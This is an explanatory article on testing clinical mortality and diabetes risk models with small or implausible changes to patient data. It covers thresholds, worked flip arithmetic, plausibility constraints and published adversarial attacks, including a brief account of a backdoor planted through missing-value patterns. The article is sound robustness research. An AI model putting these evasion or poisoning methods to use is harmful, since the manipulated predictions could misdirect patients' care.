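# Testing whether clinical risk models change their predictions when patient data are slightly or implausibly altered

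## How a risk model reaches a decision and how a small change can reverse it

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to have a certain disease, or to suffer an event such as death within a stated period. Clinicians use the estimate to help decide whom to treat, test further or watch more closely. Researchers can test such a model by altering some of the values in a real patient's record and running the model again. If a trivial change reverses the result, or a serious one leaves it unchanged, the model may be unsafe to rely on, even if it scores well on average. Much of this method comes from research on image recognition, and it needs a good deal of adapting because nobody can tell by eye whether two patient records are equivalent.

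### From a record to a probability, and from a probability to an action

A risk model receives a patient profile, the set of values recorded for one patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and diagnosis codes. It returns a number between 0 and 1. A common task is to predict whether a patient will die before leaving the hospital, known as in-hospital mortality. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* reports that this happens to about 2% of patients admitted to US hospitals. The hope is that identifying these patients early will improve both their care and the running of the hospital.

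Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested mortality models on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Of the 21,139 records, 13.2% ended in death. Each record held 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, over 48 hours. Preprocessing turned each record into 76 features per hour, or 3,648 numbers in total. The neural networks they tested used these numbers to calculate a single probability of death.

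A probability treats nobody. To get an action out of it, someone has to choose a decision threshold *t* and a rule: intervene if the predicted risk is at or above *t*, otherwise do not. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, derive the threshold from the consequences of being wrong. Suppose that the model is calibrated (of 100 patients given a risk of 30%, about 30 have the outcome) and that leaving a healthy patient alone costs nothing. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then

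*t* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + benefit of a correct intervention).

Their example is a model for ovarian cancer. They put the harm of an unneeded operation at 5 and the benefit of catching a cancer at 80, both in rough percentages of patients who die or suffer severe harm, so the formula gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. The threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients in the same data is 31%, but choosing it tacitly treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded operation. The same model catches 98% of the cancers and correctly identifies 61% of the benign cases at the 6% threshold, compared with 88% and 85% at 31%.

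Many thresholds in the research literature are chosen by statistical criteria. Pias and colleagues tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on their validation data and kept one that balanced two accuracy measures, which was 0.22 for their mortality curves. Wynants and colleagues warn that another sample from the same population could produce a different threshold. Moving the threshold changes which patients are easy to flip, meaning that their prediction moves from one side of the threshold to the other, so the results of a test for flips depend on the threshold as well as the model. How much harm a flip does depends on the action tied to the threshold. In neurocritical care, *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports that nearly 70% of the patients whom a mortality model classed as high-risk survived to discharge, and warns against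 limiting treatment on the basis of the model's threshold.

### Altering the input, and who might do it

A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more values in a patient profile. It may be random, like the scatter between two readings of the same blood pressure, or adversarial, meaning that it was found by searching for the change that damages the prediction most. Testers use random perturbations to learn how often ordinary error would reverse a prediction, and adversarial ones to learn whether any permitted change could. Either way, the tester has to set a perturbation budget, which limits how large the change may be and which features it may affect. For images, the usual limit is a mathematical distance between the original and altered pictures. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, point out that applying such distances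 to tables often produces rows that break the structure of the data, for instance by putting one case in two mutually exclusive categories.

The word "adversarial" suggests an enemy, and the vocabulary comes from computer security. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker knows. A tester with white-box access knows the model's inner workings, including its parameters. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and various grey-box cases lie between the two. White-box access is a strong assumption about an outside attacker, but NIST defends it as a way to test for the worst case. It is a much weaker assumption about a hospital auditing a model it built. A hospital that rents a vendor's model may have only black-box access.

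*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on healthcare AI, describes who might have a motive to manipulate a model. Patients supply some of their own data, increasingly so in telemedicine, and could distort it slightly to move up a surgical waiting list. Clinicians enter data and query the model without seeing inside it, and a dishonest one could use it to justify unnecessary treatment. Security researchers have paid little attention to disease risk prediction, which accounted for 2% of the work in the survey, compared with 41.1% for diagnosis from images. The tests are worthwhile even without malice, because a mistyped digit has the same effect on a model as a forged one. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) used an attack to find the measurements in a record where an error would do the most harm.

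The changes discussed here are made to the input of a finished model, which NIST classifies as evasion. Poisoning corrupts the data from which the model learns, and a flip that results from it has a different meaning. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) planted a particular pattern of missing values in a small part of the training records for a mortality model and reversed the outcomes in those records. The finished model then gave the planted answer when a new record had the same pattern. Poisoning 0.4% of the training set brought a 98% success rate against the simplest of their four models, while performance on untouched records hardly changed. Those flips happen because someone planted the trigger. In a model trained without such tampering, the cause of a flip has to lie in the model, the data or the position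 of the threshold.

### Flipping too easily and not moving at all

Tests can reveal two kinds of failure, and a model can have both. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that neural networks are too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too invariant to relevant ones. They attributed part of the problem to the standard training objective, which does not require the network to use every relevant feature. A mortality model trained this way could score well while ignoring glucose almost entirely, if other measurements were enough to classify most of the patients in the data.

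*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the two failures exactly. Let *f* be the model, *x* an input it classifies correctly, *x\** an altered version within a distance ε of *x*, and *O* an oracle that always returns the true class. The model is too sensitive if *f*(*x\**) differs from *f*(*x*), a definition that assumes changes within ε do not alter the true class. It is too invariant if *f*(*x\**) equals *f*(*x*) although *O*(*x\**) differs from *O*(*x*).

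The assumption in the first definition causes the difficulty. For every input, there is some smallest change that alters its true class. A model should keep its prediction the same for changes smaller than this, but one trained to do so across a larger budget will also keep its prediction when the class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within a stated limit. The researchers then edited images by hand, within the same limit, until people read them as different digits. The model agreed with people on 12% of the edited images. The researchers also proved that constructing a distance that always ranks inputs of the same class as nearer than inputs of another class is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, so looking for a better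 distance measure does not make the problem easier.

The evidence comes from digits, which people can identify by looking. Nobody can tell from a profile whether a patient will die, and of two patients with identical profiles one may live, so medical knowledge has to stand in for the oracle. Distance alone cannot show whether a change matters. A rise in systolic pressure from 110 to 130 mmHg means little, but an equal fall from 110 to 90 may mean shock. The second failure is a lack of what Pias and colleagues call responsiveness, a model's ability to react to substantial changes in its input, for example by raising the predicted risk of death when a patient's condition collapses.

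### The arithmetic of a flip in an invented model

The simplest risk model in wide use is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and treats the sum as the log-odds of the outcome, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the outcome's probability. As an example, an invented mortality model has four features, each standardised so that one unit is one standard deviation. The weights are 0.8 for age, 0.5 for systolic pressure (standard deviation 20 mmHg), 0.4 for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, and 0.3 for glucose. The threshold is 20%, which by the threshold formula above would suit a hospital that judges the benefit of a correct alarm to be four times the harm of a false one. The positive weight on pressure is a simplification, since low pressure is often the greater danger in intensive care, but the sign does not affect the argument.

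An invented patient has a predicted risk of 18%, or −1.516 in log-odds. The threshold is 20%, or −1.386, so the patient is 0.13 below it. Age cannot change. If the other three features all rise by the same number of standard deviations, the log-odds rise by 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 per standard deviation. A rise of 0.13/1.2, or about 0.11 standard deviations, in each feature is therefore enough to reverse the decision. For blood pressure this is about 2 mmHg, which is within the normal variation between two readings taken minutes apart. If only blood pressure changes, it must rise by 0.13/0.5 = 0.26 standard deviations, or about 5 mmHg.

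The same steps give a rule for any linear model. Let each feature that the test may touch move by at most ε standard deviations, up or down. The score changes by the sum of each weight times the movement of its feature. That sum is largest when every feature moves the full ε in the direction that its weight favours, and it then equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The prediction flips once this reaches the gap, so the smallest sufficient change is

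ε\* = gap in log-odds / (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₖ|),

where the sum runs over the *k* features that may move. For the invented model it gives the following figures.

| Predicted risk | Gap to the 20% threshold (log-odds) | All three features move (standard deviations) | Pressure's part in that move | Pressure moves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1 mmHg | 3 mmHg |
| 18% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 2 mmHg | 5 mmHg |
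| 15% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 6 mmHg | 14 mmHg |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 14 mmHg | 32 mmHg |
| 5% | 1.56 | 1.30 | 26 mmHg | 62 mmHg |

For the patient at 5%, all three features would have to change by 1.3 standard deviations at once to move the prediction across the threshold. That includes a 26 mmHg change in pressure, which is not small. The size of the change needed depends as much on the threshold as on the patient. If the threshold were 6%, the patient at 18% would be well above it, and all three features would have to fall by about one standard deviation to bring the prediction below it.

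The denominator, the sum of the absolute weights, grows with the number of features. If a linear model takes the 3,648 inputs of an intensive-care grid, each with a weight of only 0.001, the absolute weights sum to about 3.6. The prediction for the patient at 18% then flips when every input moves by 0.04 standard deviations, although each input alone has almost no effect. A prediction from a long record can therefore be easy to flip without any fault in the shape of the model.

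Any model that flags some patients and not others, whether a bedside score or a deep network, will reverse some decisions after a small change in the data. If a flagged patient's profile is changed in small steps into that of an unflagged patient, the decision must change at some step, and the profiles just before and after that step can be as close together as the measurements allow. Wynants and colleagues make a similar point about care: patients with nearly the same risk can receive different treatment because they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. In the invented example, changes of up to 0.11 standard deviations can flip the decision for everyone with a predicted risk between 18% and about 22%, and the number of patients in that band depends more on the ward than on the quality of the model. A count of flips alone is therefore hard to interpret. It helps to know how far each patient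 was from the threshold and how far the probability moved.

The example also shows the other failure, in which the model responds too little to a large change. If the systolic pressure of the patient at 5% rises by 60 mmHg, from 120 to 180, and nothing else changes, the predicted risk rises to 19% and the patient stays below the threshold. Halving all the model's weights would make it less sensitive to small changes, but also to large ones. The patient at 18% would then need a change twice as large to cross the threshold, and the rise of 60 mmHg would take the patient at 5% only to 10%.

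### Why some models flip far from the threshold, or in odd directions

A linear model is predictable because the same change always moves the log-odds by the same amount. Other models lack this regularity, and in some, a small change reverses the decision for patients whose decision would not change under the linear rule.

Models built from decision trees change their predictions in steps. A tree sorts patients by yes-or-no questions, such as whether systolic pressure is below 80 mmHg, and gives every patient in a branch the same value. Adding up hundreds of trees makes the steps finer but does not remove them. If the steps at 80 mmHg together add 0.5 to the log-odds (again an invented figure), the decision for a patient at 14% risk reverses when the reading falls from 81 to 79. In the linear model above, the same reversal would take a drop of about 17 mmHg. Between steps the prediction stays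 the same, so a tree model can fail to respond to a change that any nurse would report.

Sharp steps in predicted risk can reflect real patterns in the data. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted tree-based models to hospital records and found that the mortality of pneumonia patients rose sharply as systolic pressure dropped below 80 mmHg. They attribute this to clinicians, who tend to change treatment at round numbers, so that outcomes change there too. If so, the model has learned something true about past care, but the flip at 80 still makes no sense as a description of the patient's body. Predicted risk can also fall as a measurement becomes more abnormal. In three successive versions of the Boston intensive-care database, patients with serum sodium above 155 mEq/L died less often than patients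 at 145, apparently because severe cases received vigorous treatment and mild ones did not. Lengerich and colleagues expect any accurate model of these data to learn the same pattern, whatever its type. A patient's worsening condition can therefore cause such a model to stop flagging them as high-risk.

A neural network's output changes smoothly with its inputs, but the change can be steep. Sun and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a record hour by hour, to predict in-hospital mortality from 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours. It separated survivors from deaths well, with an area under the curve of 0.91. Yet for more than half of the patients it correctly predicted to survive, changing about 3% of the entries (some 27 of 912) reversed the prediction to death. Most of these changes were in the latest hours, and none had to exceed 0.15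 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing a prediction from death to survival was harder. The effect of an error could also depend on its timing. For their sample patients, overstating sodium pushed the result towards survival when the error came several hours before the prediction, but towards death when it came in the final hour.

Each measurement is scaled to its full range, so a change of 0.15 is not always small. If a pressure ranged from 60 to 180 mmHg in the data, it would be 18 mmHg. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to complex networks, which can have fragile decision boundaries, and add that sparse and noisy records make the problem worse. However, they did not run the same attack on a linear model, and by the rule above, small changes might also reverse the predictions of a linear model with 912 inputs. They also observe that patients near the boundary needed smaller changes. The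 result shows that the network's predictions are easy to reverse, but does not show how much of this is due to its being a neural network.

Pias and colleagues did compare model types, and their results show more directly how predicted risk changes with a measurement. They varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score for eye, verbal and motor responses in which lower scores are worse. One of their networks predicted a mortality risk of 0.58 for a patient with full eye and verbal scores and a motor score of 3. Lowering the motor score to 1, which is worse, reduced the predicted risk to 0.01. Logistic regression gave smooth surfaces on the same scale, but for each vital sign it predicted high risk at only one end of the range. This is expected of a model whose score follows a nearly straight line as a measurement rises, since a straight line cannot go up at both ends.

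Changing which values are recorded as missing can also flip a prediction. Joe and colleagues report that, on average, 57% of the cells in intensive care records are empty. Preprocessing fills each gap with the last recorded value or, if there is none, with a default such as 59 mmHg for diastolic pressure. The model often also receives a second grid that marks each cell as measured or filled in. These marks improve accuracy, probably in part because staff order more tests for patients who worry them. But each mark is either 0 or 1, so it cannot change by a small amount. If the invented model had a weight of 0.3 on "creatinine measured", ordering the test would raise the patient's predicted risk from 18% to 23% before anyone had seen the result. The triggers planted by Joe and colleagues show that a pattern of gaps can determine a mortality prediction on its own, but not how often a model trained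 without such triggers relies on gaps so heavily.

A model will return a probability for any profile in the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data. For such profiles, the prediction depends more on the type of model than on medicine. If a typist adds a zero and turns a pressure of 120 into 1,200, the invented logistic model adds 27 to the log-odds and reports a risk of practically 100%. A tree model treats 1,200 like any other value above its highest cut point. A neural network's prediction depends on how its fitted surface happens to continue beyond the data. Real patients can also fall outside the training data. The patient in the coma-scale example, who talks normally but cannot move at all, is possible, for instance after a spinal injury, but must be rare, which may be part of the reason the network went wrong. Ordinary validation is unlikely to reveal such behaviour.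 As Pias and colleagues note, it usually relies on a held-out 10 to 15% of the same dataset, in which the critical conditions are as scarce as they were in training.

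## Which changes to a patient record are small, plausible or impossible

Before testers count how often predictions flip, they have to decide which altered records are fair to try. An image looks the same to a person if no pixel changes by more than a few shades. The equivalent change to a patient profile is one that a clinician reading the record would not notice or question. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) calls this imperceptibility and argues that distance alone does not capture it. A small change to a record can be impossible and a large one can be ordinary, so a perturbation budget needs both a limit on size and separate rules about what can be true of a patient.

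### Why distances made for images fail on patient records

Researchers who study attacks on images usually measure the size of a change with one of three distances. The ℓ₁ distance is the sum of the absolute changes, ℓ₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change. All three weight a one-unit change equally wherever it occurs, which is reasonable for pixels because their values all run from 0 to 255.

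Patient records mix units, so the numerical size of a change can be a poor guide to its clinical importance. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure rises by 10 mmHg and their creatinine doubles from 1 to 2 mg/dL. The pressure change is numerically ten times larger, but it may be noise, while the doubled creatinine suggests a serious loss of kidney function. If the laboratory reports creatinine in µmol/L, the same rise is 88 units, almost nine times the pressure change.

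Testers usually compare changes in features with different units by dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation or by its range in the data. Neither divisor has a clinical meaning, and one wrong value can distort the range. If blood pressures in a dataset run from 60 to 180 mmHg, a single value mistyped as 1,200 makes the range almost ten times as wide, so every scaled change in blood pressure shrinks to about a tenth of what it would have been.

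Features also depend on one another. Systolic and diastolic pressure, for example, tend to rise and fall together. If both are standardised and their correlation is 0.6 (an invented figure), raising both by one standard deviation gives an ℓ₂ distance of 1.41. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives the same distance, although this change is much stranger. He and colleagues measure this strangeness with the Mahalanobis distance, √(δV⁻¹δᵀ), where δ is the row of changes and V is the covariance matrix of the data. For one-standard-deviation changes to two features with correlation ρ, it equals √(2/(1 + ρ)) when both rise and √(2/(1 − ρ)) when they move in opposite directions. With a correlation of 0.6, these distances are 1.12 and 2.24.

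Even this distance measures only how usual a record is, not whether it is possible. For a patient with a blood pressure of 92/88 mmHg, raising the diastolic value by 6 mmHg is a small change by any of these measures. But the result, 92/94, is impossible because the diastolic value is the lowest pressure between heartbeats and cannot exceed the systolic value.

Categories have no natural distance between them. Most models receive a diagnosis as a row of zeros with a single 1, known as one-hot encoding. The ℓ₂ distance between any two diagnoses is then √2, whether they are two types of pneumonia or pneumonia and a broken wrist. Numbering the diagnoses would be worse because it would impose an order that they don't have.

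Some features, such as age, cannot change. If age could rise along with the other three features of the invented mortality model, the patient at 18% would cross the threshold after a rise of 0.065 standard deviations in each (0.13/2.0) instead of 0.11. The prediction would look easier to flip than it is, because the test would include a change that no patient can undergo.

He and colleagues therefore propose seven properties. Four have formulas: proximity (an ordinary distance), sparsity (the number of features changed), deviation (the Mahalanobis distance) and sensitivity, which divides each change by the feature's standard deviation so that changes to features that vary little count for more. The other three require knowledge of the field. Fixed features must keep their values, every value must be feasible, and related features must remain consistent with each other.

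### Five kinds of implausible input

Some values are impossible regardless of the rest of the record, such as a systolic pressure of 1,200 mmHg, a negative age or a body temperature of 98.6 °C. Limits on individual features are enough to detect them.

In other profiles, each value is normal on its own but the values cannot occur together. Examples are the blood pressure of 92/94 and a total Glasgow Coma Scale score that differs from the sum of its eye, verbal and motor parts.

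When a record covers a period of time, the change between two entries can be impossible even if each entry is plausible on its own. For example, a patient who is 70 at one visit cannot be 17 at the next, and a patient's recorded weight would not drop by 30 kg overnight unless the patient had an amputation or was weighed on a different scale.

Very rare profiles differ from errors because they may describe real patients. Examples include the patient mentioned earlier who talks normally but cannot move at all, and a person with a body mass index (BMI) above 65. Statistical filters tend to flag these profiles along with the errors because both lie far from the rest of the data.

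The hardest errors to detect are believable values that are wrong for the patient. A creatinine result may belong to another patient, or a weight may come from last year's admission. Unit errors can also produce believable values. An insulin level of 60 pmol/L is about 10 mIU/L, but if someone enters 60 in a field meant for mIU/L, the value still looks ordinary. Catching these errors requires an earlier result or a second measurement, because no rule can detect them from the profile alone.

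### Writing constraints and enforcing them

A feature constraint is a rule that every valid profile must obey. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use a small formal language for such rules. It compares arithmetic expressions and joins the comparisons with "and" and "or". An expression can contain features, constants and the original value of a feature, written here with a subscript 0. The language covers fixed features, ranges, types and relations. Applied to a patient record, it could give rules like these:

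| Kind of rule | Example | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | sex = sex₀ | A change of recorded sex |
| Direction of change | age ≥ age₀ | A patient who grows younger |
| Range | 20 ≤ systolic ≤ 350 | A misplaced digit |
| Type | ventilated ∈ {0, 1} | A patient who is 0.4 ventilated |
| Relation | diastolic ≤ systolic | A pressure of 92/94 |
| Conditional relation | pregnant = 0 or sex = female | A pregnancy in a patient recorded as male |

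A change δ to a profile *x* is permitted if the size of δ is at most ε and *x* + δ satisfies Ω, the whole set of rules. A test needs both the size limit and the rules because they exclude different changes.

Enforcing the rules is harder than writing them, because most searches for a flip follow the model's slope or send it repeated queries, and neither method uses medical knowledge. One solution is a penalty that measures how badly a profile breaks a rule. For diastolic ≤ systolic, the penalty is the larger of zero and diastolic minus systolic, so 92/94 has a penalty of 2 and 92/88 has none. Simonetto and colleagues subtract the penalties from the quantity the search maximises. Where a rule sets one feature equal to an expression, their program also recalculates that feature after each step, as it would the coma-scale total after a change in the motor score. A final check counts any flip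 that still breaks a rule as a failure.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) first looks for an alteration that flips the model's prediction while keeping each feature's type and range valid. It then passes the altered record to a logic solver, which changes as few features as it can to make the record satisfy the remaining rules. These changes can undo the flip, so the system has to check the prediction again.

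Ben-Tov and colleagues also allow no numerical feature to move by more than 1/30 of its range, which would be 4 mmHg for a pressure running from 60 to 180 mmHg. They then try to reduce the number of features that change. Others have assigned each feature a price in money, which makes sense for fraud. In a medical record, the penalty for changing a value could instead reflect how easily that value goes wrong. It would be low for a pain score that the patient reports and high for a sodium level from a laboratory analyser.

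### An attack on diabetes records without constraints

He and colleagues ran five attacks that had no such rules against logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network. In one of their five datasets, the models predict diabetes from eight numerical features in 768 records. The models misclassified 72% to 78% of the altered records in this dataset, except under one attack, which reached only 26% against the support vector machine. Because the models were 75% to 77% accurate before the attacks, reversing almost every prediction, right or wrong, would produce a rate near 75%.

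In the successful pairings, the attacks altered an average of between 7.4 and 8.0 of the eight features. One record described a 23-year-old with a BMI of 29.7 and a blood glucose of 74 mg/dL two hours after a test drink, whom logistic regression correctly classed as not diabetic. LowProFool, the only one of the five attacks designed for tabular data, raised the glucose to 199, the BMI to 67.10 and the age to nearly 42, and cut the insulin level from 45 to 2.65 mIU/L. Another attack, C&W, named after its inventors Carlini and Wagner, made smaller changes and barely altered the age, but it still raised the BMI to 46, which at constant height means a 55% gain in weight.

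He and colleagues judged these profiles against ranges from medical sources:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Two-hour glucose | below 140 mg/dL normal; 140–199 impaired tolerance; 200 or more diabetes |
| Diastolic pressure | below 80 mmHg normal; 80 or more high |
| Skinfold thickness at the triceps | 23.6 ± 7.5 mm |
| Two-hour insulin | 16–166 mIU/L |
| BMI | five classes from below 18.5 (underweight) to 35–39.9 (obese, class II), then 40 or more (severe obesity) |

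They call the insulin of 2.65 infeasible and the BMI of 67.10 unrealistic. However, most of the cutoffs behind these judgments separate healthy people from ill ones and do not mark what is possible. A test of a diabetes model that excluded every glucose value above 140 would exclude the patients the model is supposed to find. The BMI classes have no upper limit. In both worked cases that He and colleagues print, LowProFool stopped at exactly 199 for glucose and 67.10 for BMI, which suggests that it had reached the highest values in the data. If so, a real participant had a BMI of 67.10.

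The changes in the example also make the patient sicker, which is the larger problem. A glucose of 199 is one unit short of the level that indicates diabetes, so a model that changes its prediction may well be right. Calling the changed prediction an error assumes that the alteration did not affect the patient's true class, the same assumption that failed for the hand-edited digits. The high success rates on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that the models are fragile. Across the datasets, successful alterations also tended to be larger than unsuccessful ones, and He and colleagues conclude that effectiveness trades off against imperceptibility. They did not repeat the attacks with constraints, so it is unclear from their data how many predictions would still have changed.

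### Attacks that have to obey the rules

Simonetto and colleagues enforced constraints on a much larger medical dataset, with 91,713 intensive-care patients, 186 features and 30 linear relations between features. The models predicted whether a patient would survive, and 8.6% of the patients died. The researchers altered only the records of patients who had died and whose death the model had predicted, so whenever an alteration changed the prediction, the model wrongly predicted survival.

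The attack's success rate depended heavily on the model. TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, correctly identified 79.7% of the deaths before the attack and 5.3% after it, so the attack succeeded for 93% of the patients TabNet had classified correctly. STG, a network that learns to ignore some of its features, identified 77.6% of the deaths before the attack and 63.8% after it, which is a success rate of 18% for the attack. The success rates for the other three networks were between 21% and 39%. The rules and the budget were the same for all five, so the differences must come from the models or from how well the search suits each of them.

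These rates are constrained because the scoring accepts only valid profiles. Under the same scoring, LowProFool, which ignores relations between features, did not reduce the accuracy of any of the five models. It may have found no flips, or the profiles it found may have broken a rule or exceeded the budget.

An altered record can obey every validity rule and still describe a different, healthier patient. When Simonetto and colleagues kept all the rules but raised the limit on ℓ₂ distance from 0.5 to 5, each of the five models identified fewer than 9% of the deaths. Even a limit of 0.5 may be too high. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, that limit allows one measurement to change by half its range, or 25 measurements to change by a tenth of their ranges each.

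Somebody also has to write the rules, and 30 relations are unlikely to cover everything that links 186 features. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead extract their rules from the data as denial constraints, which list conditions that cannot all hold at once. A medical example would be "sex is male and pregnant is yes". Their program keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the data violate it, because real data contain errors. They tested the method on phishing websites, bank customers and personal incomes, so it has no medical results.

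A set of mined rules can wrongly reject genuine records or wrongly accept impossible ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both errors on the bank data, using four known rules to create false records. A set of 100 mined rules accepted 99.1% of the genuine records but caught only 7.1% of the false ones. A set of 5,000 accepted 88.3% of the genuine records and caught 75.1% of the false ones, while a set of 3.5 million accepted only 14% of the genuine records and caught every false one. The researchers chose 5,000 rules per dataset, which rejected between 5% and 15% of real test records.

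In a hospital, those rejected records would probably belong to unusual patients. One of the four known rules for the bank data is that students are single and at most 35 years old, which holds for 99.8% of customers. A program could just as easily learn that pregnant patients are under 50, and it would then treat the record of a real pregnant patient aged 52 as impossible.

Stricter rules can greatly reduce the success rate. On the bank data, CaFA found valid flips for about 78% of records under a loose set of rules and about 30% under a much better set, so most of the apparent weakness lay in records that the better rules exclude. Letting the search use the rules raises the success rate. In a separate test on phishing data, with rules from an older mining method, valid flips rose from 77.7% to 87.6% when the system could use the rules to repair its records, and from 3.3% to 67.1% for an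 ordinary gradient attack. A low success rate under constraints may therefore mean only that the search was not designed for them.

A record that passes the rules may still be impossible. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 live phishing sites and tried to rebuild them by hand to match the altered records. They could do this and still evade the detector for up to about 55% of the sites. Following the mined rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible. Researchers cannot alter a patient to match a record, so the closest medical equivalent would be to ask clinicians which altered records they find believable.

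In the preprint *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, independent researcher Liu (2025) applied 247 medical rules to altered survey answers. The attacked system chooses each question based on earlier answers, then predicts whether the person will die within four years. The data were 182,630 records from a US health survey, with 50 features each. Liu altered 1,000 correctly classified records using six attacks at seven limits on the size of the change. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 33% to 65%.

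The rules corrected some absurd changes. When an attack marked a man as pregnant, the program reset the pregnancy value and kept the other changes. Another attack lowered a 25-year-old's BMI from 35 to 18, and the program raised it to 22.5. The corrected profile is believable, but not for this person, who would have had to lose more than a third of their weight.

Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible records, but this is the share of attack and budget combinations (41 of 42) that passed a range check, not the share of altered records that a doctor would accept. Some of the rules would also reject ordinary patients. One sets an upper limit of 140 mmHg on systolic pressure for anyone under 60, though it cannot have affected the results because blood pressure is not among the 50 features.

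The budgets, which limit how far each feature can change, matter more. Liu scaled each feature from −1 to 1 and used budgets of 0.1 to 2.0. A change of 2.0 moves an answer from one end of its scale to the other, so the averages combine results for slight and very large changes. At the smallest budget, which lets age change by about three years, the attacks succeeded for 18% to 37% of records. These figures are more informative than the averages, although a person's age should not change at all and a yes-or-no answer cannot change by 0.1. Liu does not report success rates without the 247 rules, so readers cannot tell how many changed predictions the rules prevented.

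### Whether a flip on an impossible patient matters

One view is that flips on impossible profiles are irrelevant to real patients. Simonetto and colleagues take this view in their scoring, where an invalid flip counts as a failed attack. The drop from 78% to 30% on the bank data supports them, since a tester with loose rules would have reported a weakness more than twice as large. There is also no limit to the number of impossible profiles, and some models are bound to flip on them, as the invented logistic model does at a pressure of 1,200 mmHg.

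Hospitals can produce impossible profiles without any attacker. If someone enters a glucose of 5.5 mmol/L in a field meant for mg/dL, the record shows a level too low for a patient to stay conscious. Staff also swap the systolic and diastolic blood pressures, and sensors slip off and send zeros. The model may then use these values in its predictions.

This is a good reason to test impossible inputs, but not the ones that a search usually finds. Real errors multiply a value by 10, 18 or 88, swap two fields or repeat an old reading, and they often affect one feature at a time. The attacks on the diabetes data instead moved seven or eight features together, each in the direction that hurt the model most. A tester who is worried about errors should reproduce real ones, many of which will produce believable values. For example, an arterial pressure sensor reads about 7 mmHg too high if it hangs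 10 cm below the heart, and a change of 5 mmHg is enough to flip the prediction for the invented patient at 18%.

Defenders of such tests also argue that a flip on an impossible profile shows what the model relies on, but how far this is true depends on the type of model. In logistic regression, a flip at a blood pressure of 1,200 mmHg reflects the same weight that applies at 130, though it would be simpler to read the weight directly. A neural network's behaviour so far outside the data may be unrelated to its behaviour within them.

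The argument is stronger for fixed features. A person's recorded race doesn't change between two predictions, but the altered profile may describe another possible person, and comparing the two predictions shows whether the model treats them differently. He and colleagues give an example from data on criminal reoffending, in which an attack changed a man's race and the prediction went from medium-low to high risk. The same attack also cut his age from 80 to 18 and gave him 38 previous offences, so the changed prediction alone does not show that race mattered, although the model's weights do. To learn from a changed prediction whether a model relies on a feature, the tester has to change only that feature.

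The meaning of a flip therefore depends on the kind of input that caused it:

| Input | What a flip shows | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value | The system accepts data that it should stop; little about real patients | Refuse and name the value |
| Impossible combination | The system does not check the values against each other | Refuse and name both values |
| Impossible change over time | Possibly nothing wrong with the model, since the new entry may deserve a different prediction | Refuse until someone corrects the history |
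| Possible but very rare profile | A weakness that could harm a real patient, if clinicians disagree with the new prediction | Predict with a warning, or leave the decision to a clinician |
| Believable value, wrong for this patient | After a small error, a decision that measurement noise can reverse; after a large one, a model that follows false data | Predict, and repeat the measurement if the decision depends on it |

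For an impossible profile, a stable prediction is no better than a flip. Whether a prediction ought to change depends on the true class of the altered input, and a patient who cannot exist has no true class. Suppose the invented patient's record shows a blood pressure of 1,200 mmHg. The typist may have added a zero to 120, in which case the model's risk estimate should be 18%, below the threshold, or put a 1 in front of 200, in which case it should be 62%, far above it. A model that kept this patient's risk at 18% whatever the pressure reading would pass a test that counts flips, but staff would have no sign that anything was wrong. If the model instead refused to predict and identified the pressure reading as the reason, staff could check the monitor.

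Refusing a record takes time. Treating the suspect value as missing instead can change the predicted risk, because the presence or absence of a test result can itself affect the prediction. The limits also have to be wide enough to accept records from very sick people. If a hospital used Liu's limit of 140 mmHg to decide which records to refuse, its model would return no prediction for a 50-year-old with dangerously high blood pressure.

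## Finding the smallest change that flips a prediction

Rules about plausible records say which alterations are fair to try, but the tester still has to find one that flips the prediction. Trying them all is hopeless, since 20 features with ten permitted values each already make 10²⁰ combinations. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *RADAR*, state the task as a constrained problem. Given a profile *x* with true outcome *y* and a model *F*, find an altered profile *x′* such that

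distance(*x*, *x′*) < *C* and *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.

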